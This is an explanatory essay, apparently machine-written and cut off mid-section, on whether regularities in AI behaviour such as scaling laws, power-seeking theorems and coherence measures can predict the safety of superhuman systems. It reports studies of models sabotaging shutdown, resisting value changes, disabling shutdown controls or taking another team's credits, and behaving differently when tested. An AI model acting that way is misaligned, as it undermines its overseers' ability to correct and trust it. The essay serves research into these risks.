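# Whether regularities in the behaviour of superhuman AI can be found before safety depends on them

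## The question and the background it needs

Developers can predict some properties of a large AI model before they train it. They train a series of small models, measure how a quantity such as prediction error changes with size, fit a formula to the measurements and use it to calculate the value for a much larger model. Such a formula, called a scaling law, links a measured quantity to the size of a model, the amount of its training data or the computing power used in training. Scaling laws are one type of empirical regularity, a pattern that researchers find by measurement, that holds across many systems or situations and that is precise enough that a test could prove it wrong. Researchers do not yet know whether they can find such regularities in the behaviour that matters to safety, such as deceiving users or exceeding the limits of a task. Nor do they know whether the regularities would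 still hold for systems more capable than people, or would be found early enough to be useful.

Measurement matters so much here because nobody specifies the behaviour of a modern AI model in advance. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times, using an enormous amount of computing power, and produce a system that nobody can fully describe. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Pachocki adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which would explain how what a model learns in training carries over to situations outside it, and thinks the field is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, forecasts of how the next model will behave have to rest largely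 on patterns in how earlier models behaved.

### Four conditions on a useful regularity

A regularity in AI behaviour would help to keep a superhuman system safe only if it met four conditions. It must concern behaviour that matters for safety, and researchers must be able to measure it in systems whose work people can still check. It must also hold for superhuman systems, and researchers must establish it before a system fails in a way that people cannot correct.

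Many regularities in AI models concern something other than behaviour. The best-known example is prediction error on unseen text. OpenAI released its own record of this error in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A model's prediction error does not establish what it can do, let alone what it will do. When the record came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of error (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

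Measuring conduct is harder than measuring prediction, even on today's systems. The think tank CFG, in *AI governance challenges part 1*, gives the example of a hundred tests for lying. One lie is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers establish only that it did not lie in those hundred scenarios. A model that lied in 3% of such scenarios would still pass all hundred tests about one time in twenty, and that assumes the scenarios resemble the ones it will meet in use. They may not, because many current systems can tell when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a study of how to make AI agents obey the law, discusses this evaluation awareness and warns that superhuman agents might avoid open violations while committing covert ones that people cannot easily detect. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling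 Laws*, therefore separates observed, audited and true alignment, where alignment means roughly that an AI tries to do the right thing by human standards. Canale proves that an audit which uncovers hidden failures and raises no false alarms never underestimates true alignment, so any error it makes is an overestimate.

If researchers study only systems that people can check, they can't observe the superhuman range they most want to know about. They must extrapolate, using a pattern measured in one range to predict what happens outside it. Researchers dispute whether patterns from today's models will carry over. The results of scaling so far give some support to each side. Large general-purpose models have mostly improved gradually as they grew, but CFG points out that abilities such as complex arithmetic have occasionally appeared or improved abruptly.

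The timing condition matters because people usually discover the limits of a pattern when something fails. A component breaks, engineers find out why, and they allow for it in the next design. The essay *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that work on superhuman AI lacks this critical feedback, so every plan, whether based on theory or experiment, is fitted without it in the hope that it will generalise. If the first clear counterexample to a regularity were a system that people could no longer stop or retrain, they would learn of the error too late to act on it. The important quantity is therefore the lead time, the interval between establishing a regularity and the first system whose safety depends on it.

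### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems in question are built around large language models, which developers train in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable.

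A model trained to predict the next token can learn more than grammar. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia writes the puzzle as a language with 17 symbols: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first sixteen symbols of a sentence describe the starting board, and each later symbol names the tile that moves. Predicting the next symbol after the starting board therefore means predicting the next move, and a model that does this reliably for any scrambled board has arguably learned to solve the puzzle.

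The usual measure of success at this stage is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69; at 10% it is 2.30, at 1% it is 4.61, and at 100% it is zero. The model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Developers compute the loss on text kept out of the training data, because a model could score well on text it was trained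 on by memorising it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole outputs, such as an answer, a program or a series of actions on a computer. A scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program that checks the result. Pachocki explains that the grader for conduct is usually another AI, which judges whether the model's actions are consistent with a written specification of good behaviour. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says this stage teaches, among other things, skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and the dispositions of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

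Pretraining loss is a property of the raw model and does not depend on any of this. Kaplan values it as a research tool because it can forecast how strong that model will be. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Much of the training that shapes a model's conduct also comes after developers measure the loss.

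### Power laws and straight lines

Most scaling laws take the form of a power law,

y = a · x^k,

where x is a measure of scale, y is the quantity of interest, a is a constant and k is the exponent. The exponent determines how fast y grows or shrinks. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^k, whatever the value of x at the start: with k = 2 each doubling makes y four times as large, and with k = −0.1 each doubling cuts y by about 7%.

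Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + k · log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope k. On a log-log plot, where equal distances along each axis stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000), a power law therefore appears as a straight line. An exponential curve, which multiplies y by a fixed factor for each fixed addition to x, bends upward on the same plot. The straight line is what makes the form so convenient for prediction. Researchers can estimate the slope from a few small and cheap models, extend the line, and later see at a glance whether the large model lands on it. Nothing in the algebra guarantees that it will, because a straight stretch describes only the range in which somebody took measurements.

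### Patterns across sizes, systems and situations

Scaling laws describe what happens across model sizes. Canale proposes one for safety. For each category of risk r, the alignment burden, meaning the effort that a training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, follows

B_r(N) = a_r · N^(α_r),

where N stands for capability and α_r is the exponent for that risk. Suppose that the budget for safety work grows in proportion to N. If N rises a hundredfold, so does the budget. The burden rises tenfold if the exponent is 0.5, a hundredfold if it is 1 and a thousandfold if it is 1.5. Below 1, then, growth makes the safety target easier to afford, and above 1 the developer falls steadily behind, into what Canale terms alignment debt.

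Other patterns hold across systems of different sizes and designs. In chess, for example, the stronger player usually wins, even when the weaker player cannot foresee the moves. This holds whether the players are people or programs, including programs of very different design, and anyone can test it by counting games. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as its example and extends the pattern to AI that acts in the real world. On this account, as such a system becomes more capable, its individual steps become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward.

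Patterns across situations concern how a single system behaves in circumstances unlike those of its training. The evidence here is mixed. Pachocki describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this account, the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. A regularity of this kind would have to specify which trained limits carry over to new circumstances.

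Evidence for a pattern along one of these lines is weak evidence for it along another. Mowshowitz observes that even prediction loss depends on the training data, the training methods and how text is split into tokens, so a smooth curve through one developer's models does not show where another developer's model will fall.

### Superhuman in some domains

A superhuman system outperforms the best human experts in a stated domain, and a generally superhuman system does so in nearly all domains. Stockfish is superhuman at chess but can do nothing else.

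In late 2026 the leading language models surpass experts in parts of mathematics but remain behind them elsewhere. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. In October OpenAI had published AI results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions. Pachocki writes that models are also becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Yet in August, writing about an earlier set of striking results, the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models were still not better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics,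 since their speed would otherwise have produced a flood of results. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people still set the priorities in OpenAI's own research and had to step in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The models also still make basic blunders, and researchers call this combination of abilities and failures jagged intelligence.

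Mathematics is unusual in that people can check a superhuman result without being able to follow it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. None of this required anyone to understand the argument, and as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks do not explain it. There is no human-readable paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even within mathematics, only some results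 have been fully checked this way. Leech and colleagues put the share of OpenAI's October results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. A claim such as "this agent deceived nobody" has no comparable formal statement that a checker could verify.

Because of this unevenness, AI systems become superhuman in one domain at a time, so "before superhuman AI" does not refer to a single date. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A system could thus be far better than experts at proving theorems while still needing help to choose a research direction. An AI has only to surpass people in enough respects, not all, to become very useful or very dangerous. Pachocki adds that the more respects there are, the harder it is to establish exactly how capable the system is. Developers may therefore be unsure whether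 a given model counts as superhuman. The time available to find a regularity also depends on the behaviour it describes. A regularity about how agents behave when they can break into most computer systems would be needed almost at once, whereas one about systems that set their own research agenda may not be needed until later.

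## What theory predicts about any highly capable agent

Some predictions about highly capable AI come from argument alone, and many of them predate large models. They concern agents in general, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome. If such an argument is valid and its premises are true of the systems that developers train, it applies to superhuman systems without extrapolation from weaker ones. Most of the disputes are about the premises.

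### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The argument that an amateur can predict Stockfish's win at chess but not its moves comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains how someone can be sure of a result without knowing any of the steps towards it. The rules of chess determine where each sequence of moves leads, but no player can work through all the sequences, and a stronger player knows where more of them lead. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, its opponent learns of a consequence of the rules that they had missed. Confidence that Stockfish will win therefore draws on knowledge that isn't reflected in anyone's best guesses about its individual moves.

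For a safety engineer, this is mostly a warning. A team that secures a system by listing the ways an AI could get out and blocking each one is relying on a forecast of the AI's moves. If this argument is right, such forecasts become less reliable as the AI becomes more capable. The engineer can still predict that if the AI is steering towards something its operators do not want, and is much stronger than they are, the operators will probably lose.

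In chess, this prediction relies on information that the engineer lacks. The rules define what each player is trying to achieve, but nobody writes down the goal of a trained model. Chess players also start with equal material, whereas an AI's operators may control its hardware, permissions and off switch. The argument doesn't establish how large a lead in skill would make up for that control. To predict what the model will do without knowing its goal, the engineer would need to identify behaviour that serves almost any goal.

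### Instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that highly capable agents with different goals would share some behaviour. An agent that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to win at chess will both do better if they keep running and have more money and computing power. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that a few such intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

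Sceptics replied that the thesis projects human instincts onto machines. Philosophers have also questioned the inference behind it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites one argument that convergent drives may be more limited in when they apply and how strongly they dominate than standard accounts suggest, and another that agents with different goals may differ in their intermediate strategies too.

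Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the thesis into mathematical form. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function R gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. They then define the power of a state s as

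POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in s can collect, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started, and the factor in front stops the value from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power, on this definition, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can either stay put or move on to one other permanent resting place has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two random draws.

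Counting end states shows how the main result works. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, A, B, C or shutdown, and then stays there for ever. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1), so only the end state matters. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward, so the best end state is something other than shutdown in three cases out of four. With a hundred end states, it would be 99 cases in a hundred. This result doesn't require the agent to have a survival instinct, because it follows from shutdown being only one of several possible outcomes.

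The theorem counts rearrangements of rewards, so it does not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them and elsewhere in 18. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. Their theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent can reach. It requires that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes and that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

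The result also implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in any particular spot in a room, although it may pass through. An agent cannot leave shutdown, however, so it has to avoid shutdown completely if it is to end up anywhere else. The theorem is about where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues give an example of an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they have no formal account of when seeking power takes power away from someone else.

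### Why trained models may not follow the theorem

The three-in-four figure gives equal weight to every assignment of rewards, but developers do not choose rewards at random. In the example, if they gave shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent would always shut down. Turner and colleagues accept that developers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards without an incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

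Optimality is another strong assumption. In complex environments even superhuman policies are rarely optimal, and the agent usually sees only part of the world's state. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a parameter can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. One of its examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule optimises nothing, yet it chooses B for five of the six numbers. The result does not apply to a rule that always chooses A, because changing the number cannot redirect it to B.

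A trained language model could resemble either rule. If developers rearranged the rewards and a model trained on the new rewards pursued whatever was now rewarded most, it would be retargetable. But a model might learn from human text to stop when told to, and keep doing so whatever the later rewards were, which would make it closer to the rule that always picks A. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore limits the prediction to learned policies insofar as they "optimize the reward function they were trained on". Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring outputs, but the resulting model does not necessarily represent the score and plan to raise it.

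In the theorem, rewards apply to states of the world, including those in which the agent is off. When developers train a language model on mathematics or code, they instead reward answers that a program can check. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such narrow rewards, together with limits on how far training may move the model from its starting point, may create less pressure to seek power than reinforcement learning in broader settings.

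### The argument that capable agents are coherent

Both the chess argument and the theorem assume that the agent steers consistently towards something. The usual defence of this assumption is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time it swaps a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with the apple and pays to swap it for the cherry, then pays again for the banana and again for the apple. It now has its original apple and three pennies fewer, and the cycle can repeat.

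An agent can avoid this if its preferences are transitive, so that whenever it prefers x to y and y to z it also prefers x to z. If they are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent, then (at least for a finite list of outcomes) a utility function U can represent them, with a higher number for each preferred outcome. Further conditions on choices under risk give expected utility, where the value of a lottery L is the average utility of its outcomes o:

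U(L) = E[U(o)].

Applying the theory to AI relies on the claim that capable agents will notice and remove inconsistencies that leave them worse off. If so, the more capable an agent is, the more its behaviour should look like the maximisation of a single utility function.

This argument has several gaps. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no view on whether a career in law is better than one in music, and a slightly higher salary in law need not settle it. The agent can still avoid a sure loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, so it avoids the money pump without having a single utility function. An agent with cyclic preferences loses money only if somebody offers it the right trades in the right order. Training will remove the inconsistencies that lower the score but may leave others. Also, if utilities can attach to whole histories,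 the fruit-swapping agent maximises utility too, because it may value the swapping. The claim that capable agents maximise some utility function can therefore be falsified only if somebody first states which outcomes count.

### Stated preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, stated the outcomes and ran a test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders and repeated it to estimate probabilities. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome has a mean μ and a variance σ², so that

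P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this fits, the more the answers look like those of an agent with one underlying ranking.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of all triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the fruit, compared with a quarter if a model answered by tossing a coin. Larger models also followed the expected utility formula more closely when the outcomes included lotteries, and in open-ended questions the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These trends are in the direction that the coherence argument predicts.

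The trend may have a different cause, however. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. A model that has absorbed the rankings implicit in human writing will give consistent answers even if nothing has penalised it for inconsistency.

Critics have also questioned what the answers measure. In the fitted utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral option. It attributes the ranking to the lack of a neutral option and describes such answers as largely a product of how researchers ask. One can reply that a truly indifferent model would split its forced choices evenly, so its fitted utilities would be equal. A forced choice can therefore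 reveal a real leaning, but it can't establish that the leaning is strong enough to affect anything the model does.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested that directly. The experimenters elicited preferences from seven models by paired choices, and again found coherent rankings. They then gave the models four writing tasks (persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese) and told each model that good performance would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. No model wrote reliably better on any task for the outcomes it had said it preferred. The models did no better work even when told it would save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake.

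The models were able to write better. *Do LLMs have desires*, a summary of the same study, reports that telling them to try as hard as possible improved the results in all four tasks, and that attaching a plainly harmful outcome made them worse. Under the instruction to try harder, 88% of 59 measured features of the text moved in the direction the judges favoured. Under the preferred outcomes, 52.5% did, about what chance would give. A commenter objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The experimenters answered that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change behaviour, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The coherence argument concerns what agents do, whereas the increasing consistency researchers have found so far is in what models say they prefer. This experiment found no sign that those preferences motivate the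 models' work.

### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In a pilot survey, four volunteers listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities that one panel ranked as more intelligent were those that the other ranked as less coherent.

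Sohl-Dickstein called the result suggestive. The few raters had similar backgrounds and disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have read purpose into simple behaviour more easily than into complex behaviour, so a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. And an agent that wastes a larger share of its ability may still achieve more if its ability grows fast enough.

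Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. They ran AI models on the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 when the model fails in the same way every time and 1 when all of its error comes from variation between runs. If a superhuman system consistently pursued a wrong goal, its failures would show up as bias. Hägele and colleagues illustrate variance with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

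The models, all current in mid-2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems that unit tests can check (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model minds being disconnected. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times.

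Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task. Because harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate but considerably less consistent. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

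Comparisons between models of different accuracy need care, as a single pass-or-fail test shows. Suppose a model passes with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is then 1 − p. The average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

The error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model improves from 50% to 90% on this test, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 only because it fails less often.

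Over many tests, the measure does contain information beyond the average pass rate. Of two models that are right 90% of the time, one that always passes the same nine tests in ten and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9. But the average pass rate sets the measure's upper limit, which is 0.6 at 60% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%, so more accurate models can appear more incoherent.

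This affects the findings differently. The software results use exactly this squared error. The multiple-choice results mainly use a related measure based on probabilities, for which the identity is not exact, but Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with squared error. Accuracy falls on longer questions, which by itself should lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose, so the finding about length is stronger than it looks. Accuracy rises with model size, so some of the increase in error-incoherence on the hardest questions could be arithmetic. Higher accuracy by itself should also raise error-incoherence on easy questions, so the decrease there is better evidence that scale makes errors more consistent, unless the remaining errors come from questions with a wrong answer key, which would count as bias. A fair comparison would match models for accuracy or divide each score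 by its upper limit.

Others have criticised the interpretation. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever errs, so the high share of variance gives no assurance that it would fail to pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments coherence stayed level or improved with model size. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains the effect of reasoning length differently, arguing that on many questions a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

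In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the "Hot Mess" research team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and revised their summary of the work. They held to their main point, which concerns the composition of errors rather than their number. They said that if a model does pursue something it was not trained to pursue, high variance implies that different runs will not pursue the same thing. They also said they trust measured scaling relationships more than thought experiments as a guide to superhuman systems.

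The paper also suggests that failures could become consistent again. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what people intended. They worry that as capability grows, the variance and the first part of the bias will shrink towards zero, leaving a model that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. Their tasks, which have clear right answers, were not designed to measure this.

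### Predictions that researchers have since observed

At the end of 2024, freedomandutility asked an online forum which theoretical claims about AI safety had been confirmed (*What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed*). The answers included claims that people would choose to let an AI "out of the box", that capable systems would not automatically be moral, that general training would make models aware of their own circumstances, and that AI would not stall at human level. Most of these are claims that something can happen, so one clear example confirms them, and none came with a rate or a date. They are evidence against the view that such things are impossible, but they are not empirical regularities that could predict how often a future system will misbehave.

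Instrumental convergence allows a stricter test because it implies that agents should take an action more often when it helps with their task. Earlier experiments reported that models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explained much of this. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove these confounds in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or moving credits from another team's budget. They varied one condition at a time, including whether the shortcut was forbidden. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

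Instrumental reasoning would produce that increase, but the uneven spread of cases across models is harder to reconcile with a law about agents in general. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, which occurred in about 17% of their runs, against roughly 2% for the other eight models. Differences in training seem to matter a great deal. The tasks also gave the agents their goals, so the experiment tested whether models break rules to finish an assignment, not whether agents with widely different goals come to want the same things.

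The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues elicited partly fit the theory. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, as the theory suggests. But they were more averse to gaining power by coercion, and their preference for non-coercive power showed no trend with scale.

Alparslan and colleagues tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. At each stage they gave it the same 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI judged the answers. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after training on example responses and 38.2% after training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. The absolute figures are uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of the answers on average. Even so, the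 fall during reinforcement learning contradicts the simple expectation that more optimisation brings more power-seeking.

It does not contradict the theorem, because the model was solving checkable problems, where it had little to gain from staying switched on or acquiring resources. A direct test would put many copies of an agent in an environment with an off switch, train each copy on a different rearrangement of the same rewards, and count how many learned to avoid the switch.

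## Scaling laws for prediction loss, and what loss says about abilities

General theories of agents predict, at most, the direction in which behaviour will change as systems become more capable. For pretraining loss, researchers have a formula that predicts its value. This is the best-tested regularity in large AI models, so its record gives some idea of how well a similar formula for behaviour could work and how it might fail.

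### The formula and its terms

This line of research began in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used. They concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to train a larger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the earlier team had extrapolated from the first part of many training runs, before the models had finished improving, and that this favoured large models with short training. Most large models of the time had therefore been trained on far too little data.

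Both papers are now history as guides to building models, but the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted is still the usual starting point:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. No model can get a loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like". The term A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both are power laws that shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

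Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and fitted the five constants by minimising the gap between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, using a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to Chinchilla, the model the team built to test its advice, and to larger versions.

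| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so making both the model and the data ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation. In the example, this cuts the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which halves the part above the floor. A further hundredfold increase halves that part again but lowers the loss by only 0.06.

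The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing power, C, between model size and data. With these constants, the best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of data as C^0.55. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 2.8 times larger and is trained on about 3.5 times as much data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters, but the formula put the best size for the same computing power at 40 billion. Developers often choose a smaller model and more data than the formula recommends, because although such a model takes more computing power to train to a given loss, it takes less to run afterwards.

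### How far the formula extrapolates

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the plots in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the main text of Hoffmann's paper gave rounded values. Rounding matters because the exponent β applies to a very large number. With 1.4 trillion tokens, changing β from 0.280 to 0.285 shrinks the data term by 13%. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

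Even with better constants, the formula can be unreliable far outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on training runs that used more computing power than the runs it was fitted to, and found that its predictions were poor and got worse as the difference in computing power grew. *Skaling* (2026) compared several formulas on the Farseer set of training runs. Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in the loss, yet its average error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it (2.46 against 0.77). The paper's own formula nearly halved the error within the range but did little better far outside it, at 2.32. When the fit used only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the error far outside the range rose to 9.82 for Hoffmann's formula and fell to 1.57 for the paper's own. A close fit to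 the available data therefore did not show which formula would extrapolate well, or how well.

Developers can predict loss better when they control the whole series of models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, as its technical report (2023) describes. Such a forecast is the strongest kind of evidence for extrapolation, because the developer makes it before the large run ends and keeps the method constant.

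### A law in compute and a trend over time

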